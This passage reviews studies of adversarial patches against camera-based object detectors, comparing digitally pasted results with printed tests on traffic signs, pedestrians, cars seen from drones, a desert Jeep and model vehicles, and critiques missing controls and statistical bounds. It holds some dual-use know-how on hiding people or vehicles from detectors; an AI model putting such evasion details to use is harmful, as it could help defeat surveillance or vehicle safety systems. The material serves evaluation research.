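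In some positions, the light mattered as much as the choice of patch. With the vase ten inches away and the weakest optimised patch in the centre, the detector found the vase in 30 of 500 frames under a halogen bulb and in all 500 under the LED. With the white square, it found the vase in 0 frames under the halogen bulb and 456 under the LED. Because the sheet stood between the camera and the vase, the patch covered more of the vase as the vase was moved back. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero suspect that this explains much of the result beyond ten inches.

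Two of the printed patches were also detected as objects, usually as a mobile phone or a remote control. This affects tests in which a patch is supposed to make a detector report something that isn't there. In *APRICOT*, such an attack can count as successful if the detector gives the patch any false label, and a detector might give a plain printed square a false label too.

D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, moved the test to a small research car whose onboard computer runs the detector YOLOv5n. To make the training pictures resemble what the car's camera would record, they removed the lens distortion from photographs of their laboratory, pasted in traffic signs of matching brightness, and put the distortion back. They trained the detector on these pictures, then optimised patches against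 a larger version of it. They restricted the patches to images that an image generator could produce, starting from a peacock, a dog and a bear.

They stuck the printed patches on a stop sign and recorded the detector's confidence for 15 seconds with the car and sign standing still. They tested five distances from 0.3 to 0.9 metres, three patch sizes and three positions on the sign, then repeated every test with plain white and black squares. The table gives the change in confidence averaged across the three positions. The third column averages the two plain squares, and the fourth averages the three optimised patches.

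| Patch size | Distance | Plain squares | Optimised patches | Extra fall from the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.30 m | +0.01 | −0.18 | 0.19 |
| Medium | 0.30 m | −0.20 | −0.30 | 0.11 |
| Large | 0.30 m | −0.25 | −0.35 | 0.10 |
| Large | 0.38 m | −0.25 | −0.30 | 0.05 |
| Large | 0.45 m | −0.11 | −0.11 | 0.00 |
| Large | 0.60 m | −0.10 | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| Large | 0.90 m | −0.05 | −0.01 | −0.04 |

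Any large square produces most of the large patches' effect, so leaving the plain squares out of the comparison makes these patches look strongest. The pattern contributed most when the patch was small and very close. At 0.45 metres and beyond, the large optimised patches did no better on average than plain paper, and at the longest distance they did worse.

Confidence in the clean sign also varied irregularly with distance, between 0.71 and 0.90, so differences of a few hundredths are within the detector's ordinary variation. D'Urso and colleagues stress that plain squares can compete with optimised patches and should be part of every printed test. They give no pasted scores for the finished patches, so the gap between pasted and printed results cannot be calculated. They also made the patches with one detector and tested them on another, which could have weakened the patches regardless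 of printing.

### Screens, cardboard figures and a missing result

Bagley and colleagues used a screen and cardboard figures because a person, unlike Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero's vase on a table, never stands in exactly the same way twice. They filmed figures of six celebrities from up to 45 degrees to either side and up to 20 degrees above and below. For each patch, they averaged the detector's highest score from each frame.

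The experimenters expected the patches to work best from straight ahead and to weaken steadily towards the sides. The results followed that pattern only roughly, and some patches still lowered the scores at steep angles. The detector's scores for the cardboard figures also fell with distance without a patch or with random noise on the screen, so a low score at 9 metres can't be attributed to the patch alone.

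The protocol shows patches on a screen, so it measures the effects of the camera, the distance and the angle, but not of the printer. Bagley and colleagues therefore dropped the non-printability score from their own patches. They also made a version of the older patch by Thys and colleagues without the score, and this version did much worse in the pasted test, leaving the detector with an AP of 44.60 instead of 24.97. Removing a penalty on colours should not make a patch worse, because the penalty only restricts the optimiser. The difference therefore probably reflects chance in the optimisation, which is a reason not to read much into the ranking of single patches.

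A revealing difference between their pasted and physical results concerns detectors that the patches were not made for. The pasted table covers seven such detectors.

| AP, pasted test | YOLOv2 (the target) | YOLOv5n | YOLOv5x | Faster R-CNN | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 92.23 | 91.89 | 88.40 | 94.54 | 77.68 |
| Patch by Thys and colleagues | 24.97 | 34.55 | 80.65 | 72.55 | 51.22 |
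| Best patch by Bagley and colleagues on YOLOv2 | 16.28 | 33.91 | 77.83 | 71.11 | 50.61 |

In the pasted test, these patches carry over moderately well, especially to YOLOv5n and to DETR, a detector with a different architecture. Bagley and colleagues repeated the experiment with the screen and the cardboard figures, but state that the results "were not good enough to be reported". The published record therefore includes the successes in the pasted test but no figures for the corresponding failure in the physical one. Other teams may have left out similar results without mentioning it. If so, averages of published physical success rates are likely to be too high, and estimates of the typical gap between the two tests too small.

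Results were less consistent with real people than with cardboard cutouts. Bagley and colleagues had volunteers hold two of the patches while moving, turning and stretching out their limbs. Both patches hid the volunteers only some of the time and failed in most cases where the person or patch had shifted or rotated. The researchers don't compare the two patches' scores, because no volunteer can repeat a pose exactly.

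### How much of a "physical-world" paper is printed

Two papers posted in April 2026 have nearly the same title and overlapping research teams. Both present patches designed to work in the physical world and transfer to unknown detectors.

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* reports more than 160 mAP figures, all from tests with digitally pasted patches, covering eight detectors, two photograph collections and five rival attacks. On the INRIA photographs, its new patch left YOLOv2 with an mAP of 0.89% and Faster R-CNN with 28.40%. The patch beat the rival attacks on every detector.

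The printed test is much smaller. The researchers tested 24-centimetre patches at three distances (0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres) and three angles, with 20 trials for each combination, or 180 in all, and present the success rates in a chart. The paper describes 1.5 metres as far range for surveillance, although a camera on a street or in a car park usually watches people from much further away. A 24-centimetre square on a person 1 metre from the lens also fills a large part of the picture, which makes a control patch especially important, but the paper describes none for the printed trials. It describes the detector as failing completely when volunteers wore the patches, but this refers to selected scenes.

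The paper's comparison with rival patches includes T-SEA and CAP, which Wei and colleagues also printed and photographed with six cameras. In the 2026 pasted test, T-SEA was stronger than CAP on six of the eight detectors. In Wei and colleagues' printed test, T-SEA hid the volunteer in 0.8% of photographs and CAP in 95.8%. The two teams may have used different versions of the patches, and Wei and colleagues tested only one detector, but an attacker who chose between the two patches by the pasted ranking would probably have picked the one that failed when printed.

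The other paper, *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, gives about 70 mAP figures, again all from pasted tests, which do include controls. Averaged over three detectors on COCO photographs, mAP was 54.24% with grey patches, 50.48% with white ones and 28.32% with the new patch. White was therefore a stronger control than grey, and comparing the new patch only with grey would have overstated its effect by about 4 points. The 2019 patch by Thys and colleagues reached 32.09%, so the new one improved on it by less than 4 points.

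The paper's evidence for printed patches is photographs with the detector's boxes drawn on them. They show vehicles outdoors, mixed scenes of people and vehicles, and people indoors, each with and without a patch. The paper claims consistently high success rates in the physical world but gives no rate, number of trials or control to support this. It also includes example pictures from CARLA, a driving simulator, where software draws the patches onto the sides and backs of trucks. The photographs show that printed patches sometimes work, but not how often they fail, which is needed for a comparison with the pasted results.

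### Prints that lost little or nothing

In Wei and colleagues' photographs, CAP and the older patch by Thys and colleagues did about as well printed as pasted, or better, although the comparison is uncertain because the confidence thresholds differed.

Ma, Aldeen and colleagues (2025) report what looks like another case in *DISPATCH*, a study of a defence against patches. They re-optimised the design by Thys and colleagues against two detectors, pasted it into the INRIA test photographs, then printed it 12 inches square and filmed a person wearing it. They took 600 frames from videos recorded indoors, in outdoor light and in outdoor shade.

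| | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| mAP, no patch | 91.0% | 96.3% |
| mAP, pasted patch | 49.8% | 51.0% |
| Printed patch, success indoors | 99% | 42% |
| Printed patch, success in outdoor light | 80% | 43% |
| Printed patch, success in outdoor shade | 100% | 36% |

The printed patch seems to have worked as well against YOLOv3 as the digitally pasted one, but Ma and colleagues counted a frame as a success whenever no box on the person had a confidence above 0.9. A detector that found the person with a confidence of 0.85 would count as fooled, although it would have drawn the box at commonly used thresholds. They chose 0.9 because the person was in plain view in every frame and should have received a high score.

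The table doesn't include the share of frames that would have counted as successes with no patch, but the defence, which redraws suspicious parts of the picture with an image generator, allows a rough estimate. After the best of three defences had cleaned the frames, the person still scored below 0.9 in 17 to 21% of YOLOv3's frames and in 0 to 9% of Faster R-CNN's. If a cleaned frame is no easier for the detector than one in which the person never wore a patch, ordinary misses explain at most about a fifth of the YOLOv3 successes. The printed patch therefore greatly affected YOLOv3's confidence, even if it hid the person in fewer than 99% of frames.

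The pasted patch looked about equally strong against both detectors, cutting mAP by 41 points on YOLOv3 and 45 on Faster R-CNN. The printed patch succeeded more than twice as often on YOLOv3 as on Faster R-CNN. Part of that difference may come from the confidence threshold of 0.9, which is stricter for one detector than the other if they assign quite different confidences to the same person.

Ma and colleagues also ran undefended detectors on 873 photographs from *APRICOT*, whose printed patches are meant to make a detector report an object that isn't there. The patches succeeded 42.4% of the time when any false label counted, but 8.2% when the detector had to report the particular object the patch was designed to imitate. For the detector SSD, the rates were 31.5% and 1.7%. The photographs were the same under both definitions of success, so changing the definition moved the result by more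 than many of the gaps between pasted and printed tests.

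## Printed patches on vehicles seen from above

Most of the people who wore or held printed patches stood within 10 metres of the camera. Cameras on drones and tall buildings view vehicles from much further away, and an attacker can put a patch only on the car's roof or the ground beside it, so a sheet of paper may cover very few pixels. But a roof is rigid and nearly flat, and is usually viewed from roughly the same direction. In printed tests from above, results have ranged from no loss in detection to complete failure of the detector.

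### Roof patches and strips around cars

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, attacked a YOLOv3 detector that they had retrained on overhead pictures of cars. They photographed a side street from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. They optimised separate patches for each place, using 780 pictures of the street and 500 of the car park, so the patches were made for the same place, height and camera angle as the later test.

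They tried two designs. One is a single 119 by 84 centimetre sheet that lies on the roof. The other leaves the car untouched and surrounds it on three sides with paper strips, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide, so a driver can park inside the pattern. They adapted the optimisation method of Thys and colleagues, with small penalties for unprintable colours and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

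Du and colleagues mainly measured how far a patch lowers the detector's objectness score for a car. For the printed roof patches, they also plotted how often the detector still found the car. They printed the patches on coated paper, put them on or around their own cars, and filmed the cars with and without them. The table gives the percentage fall in objectness. They tested the control, a random pattern, only by pasting it digitally.

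| Fall in objectness | Control, pasted | Patch, pasted | Patch, printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street, roof patch | 29% | 71% | 66% to 80% (six results) |
| Street, strips | 22% | 81% | 57% (grey car), 25% (white car) |
| Car park, roof patch | 51% | 88% | 25% (white), 49% (grey), 79% (blue) |

On the street, the roof patch worked as well printed as pasted. Its six printed results, from two cars in sun and shade, parked and moving, show an average score reduction of 73%, against 71% when pasted. The strips were much less effective when printed, and the ranking of the two designs reversed. With the cars parked in the sun, the printed roof patch cut the grey car's score by 75% and the white car's by 72%, while the printed strips cut them by 57% and 25%.

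The roof patch was less effective in the car park than on the street. The white car, parked in the sun both times, lost 72% of its score on the street and 25% in the car park. The patch, the height and the camera also differed, so any of them could be the cause. It is unclear whether light mattered. In the car park, the blue car was the only one in the shade and its score fell the most, but each car there appeared in only one kind of light, so the difference could come from the car itself. On the street, shade made no difference to the grey car.

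Du and colleagues also averaged the pasted and printed results differently. For the pasted patches, they calculated the percentage fall for each car in each picture and averaged the percentages. For the printed patches, they divided a car's average score over all the frames with the patch by its average over the frames without. Suppose the detector scores a car at 1.0 in one picture and 0.5 in another, and a patch lowers the first score to 0.2 but doesn't change the second. The falls are 80% and 0%, which average 40%, but the average score drops from 0.75 to 0.35, a fall of 53%. The two methods agree when all the scores without a patch are equal, so the choice should matter little for cars that always scored high without one. It could matter more for the blue car, whose unpatched score was visibly lower.

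The pasted test covers every car the detector found in 63 street pictures and 65 car-park pictures, while the printed test covers two or three cars. For the printed test on the street, the experimenters recorded 4,699 frames with patches and 526 without. Those 526 frames, about 21 seconds of video at 25 frames per second, are the baseline for all eight printed street results.

The printed test did not include a random pattern, so the share of the printed effect that comes from covering part of the roof is unknown. In the pasted test that share was large, especially in the car park, where a random pattern alone cut scores by 51%. The printed patch cut scores by no more than that on the grey car and by only half as much on the white one. A printed random pattern might have had a weaker effect than a pasted one, as the grey square did in the invented example.

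A patch can lower a car's objectness score without hiding the car. Du and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 to find the cars in their unpatched pictures. At that threshold, a fall of 25% from 0.9 would leave a score of 0.67, and the detector would still report the car. In one of their pictures, roof patches lowered the scores of two cars in the car park from above 0.9 to 0.32 and 0.40, enough to hide both.

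Du and colleagues also tried adding simulated rain, snow, fog and changes of sunlight during optimisation. The resulting patches did worse in the pasted test, even on pictures with simulated weather, so the team printed only the patches made without these effects. That was a sensible choice, but it means nobody knows whether the weather patches, which came out dimmer, would have done better when printed.

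### A second paper with the same printed results

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, by Woo and Lee (2026), describes the same street, car park, heights, patch sizes and coated paper as the earlier paper by Du and colleagues. Its table of printed results cites Du and colleagues and repeats all eleven of their figures. Its frame totals, 5,225 for the street and 2,126 for the car park, are the sums of the earlier paper's frames with and without patches. The two papers therefore report the same printed experiment, which should be counted once.

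The pasted results are new and agree well with the old ones. Woo and Lee report that the roof patch lowered objectness by 73% and the strips by 86%, while random patterns in the same positions lowered it by 29% and 21%, respectively. They also pasted, but did not print, a design with strips on only two sides of the car, which lowered objectness by 67%.

They attribute the strips' poor results in print to the fact that strips work by changing the car's surroundings. Software places the strips exactly each time, but on a real street a small placement error, a change of viewpoint or something lying across the paper alters how the pattern relates to the car. A roof patch moves with the car. This explanation is plausible, and the dimensions lend it some support, since an error of 10 centimetres is half the width of a strip but a twelfth of the length of the roof patch. However, neither team deliberately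 moved the strips to test it, and the printed evidence comes from two cars.

Woo and Lee also give mAP, which complicates the picture.

| Pasted patches, street | Fall in objectness | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | – | 56.2% |
| Random pattern on the roof | 29.1% | 20.0% |
| Roof patch | 72.6% | 6.0% |
| Roof patch, made with simulated weather | 53.8% | 4.1% |
| Random pattern on the strips | 20.7% | 27.3% |
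| Strips | 85.5% | 7.5% |
| Strips, made with simulated weather | 79.4% | 4.9% |

By mAP, the roof patch was already slightly stronger than the strips before either was printed, so whether the ranking reverses depends on the measure. The random pattern on the roof accounts for 36 of the 50 points that the roof patch removed, and after subtracting the effect of the random patterns, the strips are stronger again. The paper concludes from the objectness figures that simulated weather does not help, but by mAP the patches made with simulated weather were stronger for all three designs, with or without weather in the test pictures.

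Another of the paper's experiments varied the penalty on abrupt colour changes. For strips made with simulated weather, objectness fell by 33% with no penalty, by 81% and 79% with light penalties, and by 47% with the heaviest. Woo and Lee present the light penalties as the best balance between printability and strength, but they tested them only by pasting. Printing could change the ranking, since the smoother of two T-shirt patterns tested by Xu and colleagues did worse when pasted but better when worn.

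Shrestha and colleagues count Du's printed experiment twice, on opposite sides. They cite Du's paper as a report that patches do transfer to the physical world. They also cite Woo and Lee's paper as evidence of a large gap between digital and physical results, and group it with the desert experiment of Hartnett and colleagues as "two independent studies" that show this gap. Those two studies are independent of each other, but the printed half of Woo and Lee's comparison is Du's experiment. The frames support both readings, depending on whether one looks at the roof patches on the street or at the strips.

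### A complete failure in the desert

Hartnett and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, used four versions of the detector Faster R-CNN. One was trained only on everyday photographs. They retrained the other three, one each on satellite pictures (xView), pictures of cars taken from aircraft (COWC, which Du's detector was also trained on), and drone pictures of a military vehicle in the desert (OATML). They made patches for each detector with a method by Lee and Kolter that increases the detector's overall error. These patches mostly make the detector draw false boxes around the patch, and sometimes also hide real objects elsewhere in the picture.

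The small patches measured 160 by 160 pixels and the large ones 320 by 320. The control was a random patch of the same size, taken before optimisation. The table gives mAP in the pasted test, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Pasted test | Satellite pictures | Aircraft pictures | Drone pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Small random patch | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Small optimised patch | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
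| Large random patch | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| Large optimised patch | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The optimised patches clearly worked on the aircraft and drone pictures. The satellite detector had little accuracy to lose, since it scored only 0.05 without a patch, compared with about 0.22 for the xView competition organisers' published baseline. The fourth detector, which had not been retrained, scored close to zero on everything.

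On the drone pictures, the large patch reduced mAP from 0.71 to 0.02 but average recall only from 0.77 to 0.73. This recall measure counts up to 100 boxes per picture, however low their confidence. The detector therefore still drew boxes on nearly as many vehicles, and mAP fell because false boxes had higher confidence than the correct ones. Labarbarie and colleagues had found the same effect with a patch by Lee and Kolter.

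For the printed test, the team drove a Jeep around a property in the Mojave Desert while a drone filmed it, mostly from 400 feet (122 metres). They fixed patches 4 feet (1.2 metres) square to the Jeep's roof and laid others on the ground along its route, and they tried several print sizes on office paper, matte paper and fabric. They ran all four detectors on the resulting 22 videos and found no frame in which a patch worked as intended. The detectors drew no false boxes on the patches and still detected the Jeep, though they sometimes labelled it a "haul truck".

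They then checked their procedure for mistakes. When they photographed the prints up close with a phone, the satellite detector drew many false boxes on them and none on a plain white wall, so the ink had not destroyed the pattern. When they photographed the Jeep with several prints attached, the false boxes were gone. Finally, they pasted a patch into one of the desert pictures and it worked, so the desert background had not caused the failure.

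Size remains the most likely cause. One pixel of an xView picture covers 30 centimetres of ground, so a pasted patch 160 pixels wide corresponds to a sheet 48 metres wide. The printed patch was 1.2 metres wide, 40 times smaller. Its size in the video depends on the lens. If the camera's field of view was 84 degrees, the angle Shrestha and colleagues use for a typical drone, a picture 1,920 pixels wide would show about 220 metres of ground from 122 metres up. Each pixel would cover about 11 centimetres, and the whole patch would span about 11 pixels instead of 160. About 15 patch pixels in each direction would then blend into one video pixel.

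Even as digital files, these patches could not work when shrunk that much. In one of the team's test pictures, shrinking the patch to 89.5% of its size removed its effect completely, as did shrinking the background around it. The team optimised almost all of the patches at a fixed size. Adding random resizing between half and double size for one patch brought no noticeable improvement, and a print that appears 15 times smaller is far outside that range.

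So the experiment doesn't measure the gap between pasted and printed patches the way a matched comparison would. If the team pasted the patch into the desert picture at its original size, it was many times larger than the print would have looked from the drone. A patch pasted at 11 pixels might well have failed as the printed one did, leaving no gap between the two tests. Du and colleagues avoided this problem by scaling the pasted patch to roughly the size the print would have on the car.

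Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their evidence. They trained each detector for only 1 to 8 hours on a graphics processor, tried one attack method and a narrow range of paper types, left out most of the random changes that EOT would have added, and judged some results by eye. They do not claim that "no physical attack would work against any possible object detection model". They conjecture that even with far greater resources, it would be very hard to make a patch that works across a wide range of real conditions.

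The detectors were also poorly matched to the desert. The RAND team considered this realistic because many users will run a lightly retrained model in a place that was not in its training data. The team had to make its patches from other people's satellite and aircraft pictures, while Du's team had hundreds of pictures of its test street. This difference in preparation could explain much of the contrast between the two results.

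Finally, they argue that a patch matters to an attacker only if it works better than camouflage netting at hiding a vehicle or better than decoys at creating false detections. They did not test either alternative, and their patches never worked, so there was little to compare.

### Decals on model cars

Shrestha and colleagues tested a printed patch on a much smaller scale. A photograph does not record the absolute size of an object. The length of an object in pixels is

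*L*ₚₓ = *f* × *L* / *d*,

where *L* is its real length, *d* its distance and *f* the focal length of the lens in pixels. Dividing *L* and *d* by the same number leaves the result unchanged, so a model at a fiftieth of full size looks as large from 80 centimetres as the real vehicle does from 40 metres. They printed the decal that they had restricted to their printer's measured colours, fixed it to two die-cast vehicles, and took 24 pairs of photographs, each pair with and without the decal from the same position. The detector was RetinaNet.

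Their original method of calculating the distances failed because they reassembled the frame of printed markers around the scene wrongly, making its width 0.55 of its height instead of equal to it. They instead rearranged the formula to calculate the distance from the known length of each model. The photographs corresponded to altitudes from 11.6 to 49 metres, and 21 of the 24 pairs fell within the simulated range of 19 to 63 metres. In all 21 pairs, the detector found the vehicle both with and without the decal.

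No success in 21 attempts doesn't mean that the true success rate is zero. If the decal succeeds with probability *p* each time and the attempts are independent, the chance of 21 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)²¹. The largest rate that is still compatible with the result, at the usual 5% level, is the one for which that chance is exactly 5%:

(1 − *p*)²¹ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/21) = 1 − 0.867 = 0.133.

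The simulation gave a success rate of 0.121 for views from nearly straight above. This is below the trial's upper bound of 0.133, so the trial cannot exclude it. At a true rate of 0.121, the decal would fail 21 times in a row about 6.7% of the time. Three more failures would have lowered the bound to 0.117 and excluded the simulated rate.

However, the attempts were not independent. The 21 pairs come from seven camera poses, and a decal that fails from one pose will probably fail again when only the light changes. If each pose counts as one attempt, the same calculation gives a bound of 0.35, and a decal with a true success rate of 0.121 would fail all seven attempts about 41% of the time. Shrestha and colleagues used the seven poses as their unit when they analysed changes in confidence, but not when they calculated the bound.

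The simulated figure of 0.121 is uncertain because the paper's tables don't show how it was calculated. They give a success rate of 0.051 for RetinaNet over all simulated views. At that rate, 21 independent attempts would all fail a third of the time.

The decal succeeded once, in one of the three pairs outside the simulated range. These were the three closest photographs of one vehicle. The detector found the vehicle without the decal in two of them, and in one of those two the decal lowered the detector's confidence from 0.570 to 0.356. Shrestha and colleagues report this success but exclude the pair from the bound because of its low altitude, not its outcome. Counting both usable pairs would give 1 success in 23 and raise the bound to about 0.19. A modest drop was enough because the detector was barely confident of this vehicle even without the decal, whereas its confidence without the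 decal was at least 0.95 in 20 of the 24 photographs.

Across the 21 pairs, the decal lowered confidence by 0.024 on average, but most of that drop came from one pose, where confidence fell by 0.150. In the other six poses, the change ranged from a rise of 0.0002 to a fall of 0.011. Shrestha and colleagues treat the pose with the large drop as an anomaly.

They also meant to test a segmentation model on the photographs, but it outlined the vehicle well enough to be attacked in only 5 of the 24 pictures without a decal, possibly because the model vehicles looked too unlike the rendered ones it was trained on. They ask readers not to cite the bound as evidence about real vehicles outdoors, since they photographed the model vehicles indoors and on a driveway, from nearly straight above, with the decal on a pickup's cargo bed.

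*Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) describes two tests. One pasted photographs of printed patches onto targets in an existing aerial picture, and the other put patches on model aircraft. In the first, the probability that the detector gave to some targets fell by as much as 1.00, so it no longer found them. In the second, the patches worked on most of the model aircraft from various angles and distances. Like Hu and Xu's pasted photographs of stickers, the first test includes the effects of the printer and camera but not of the real distance.

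### Controls and altitude in simulation

The simulated results of Shrestha and colleagues suggest that the model-car trial had little effect to detect. In the first optimisation run, the decal made the detector FCOS miss 5.3% of vehicles and a plain cargo marking of the same size made it miss 4.9%, a net success of 0.4 percentage points. For RetinaNet, the detector in the printed trial, the rates were 5.1% and 3.4%. Shrestha and colleagues attribute between a half and nine tenths of the raw rate to simply applying an object, but their figures for Faster R-CNN (1.1% of 2.9%) give little more than a third.

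Shrestha and colleagues estimate that about 100 usable pairs would be enough to distinguish a rate of 0.121 from zero. Distinguishing 5.1% from 3.4% would take roughly 2,200 independent photographs of the decal and as many of the plain marking, by the standard calculation with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

A control patch can help the model under attack. On the simulated box truck, the segmentation model SegFormer-B0 missed much of the featureless body, and a plain grey square on the roof improved its outline of the truck in 96% of cases. The optimised decal also improved the outline, but by less than the grey square did, so its pattern reduced the benefit of having any object there. Without the controls, the attack would seem to have backfired.

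Where the patch did work, against SegFormer-B0, its success fell steeply with altitude. These figures are for views from nearly straight above.

| Simulated altitude | Vehicles that could be attacked | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 19–30 m | 68 | 69.1% |
| 30–40 m | 55 | 18.2% |
| 40–50 m | 60 | 6.7% |
| 50–63 m | 55 | 3.6% |

With the simulated lens, the two-metre decal spans about 57 pixels from 25 metres up and about 25 pixels from 56 metres. The plain marking had almost no effect at any altitude, so the fall in success with altitude is due to the pattern. Success also fell with viewing angle, from 28.9% within 10 degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees. Time of day made less difference, with success rates between 10.8% and 17.4%. All of the test pictures show the same three vehicles, so there are fewer independent cases than the table appears to show.

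RetinaNet showed no such pattern. The success rate against it stayed close to that of the plain marking at every altitude and angle. The only printed success came at the lowest altitudes, which agrees with the table, but the table is for a different model. If the simulation is right about RetinaNet, the printed decal failed against a detector that the digital version would hardly have fooled either.

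In the simulation, pasted patches also succeeded more often when they were optimised for one picture than when they had to work on all vehicles. Shrestha and colleagues took 24 simulated pictures of pickups from directly above and optimised two patches for each, one limited to printable designs and one free to use any colours and detail. Every patch made SegFormer-B0 fail on its own picture. The single printable patch meant for all vehicles succeeded on 10 of the same 24 pictures, and the unrestricted version succeeded on 14. The team calls the single-picture patches an upper bound and not an attack, because a printed decal will appear in photographs that nobody has taken yet.
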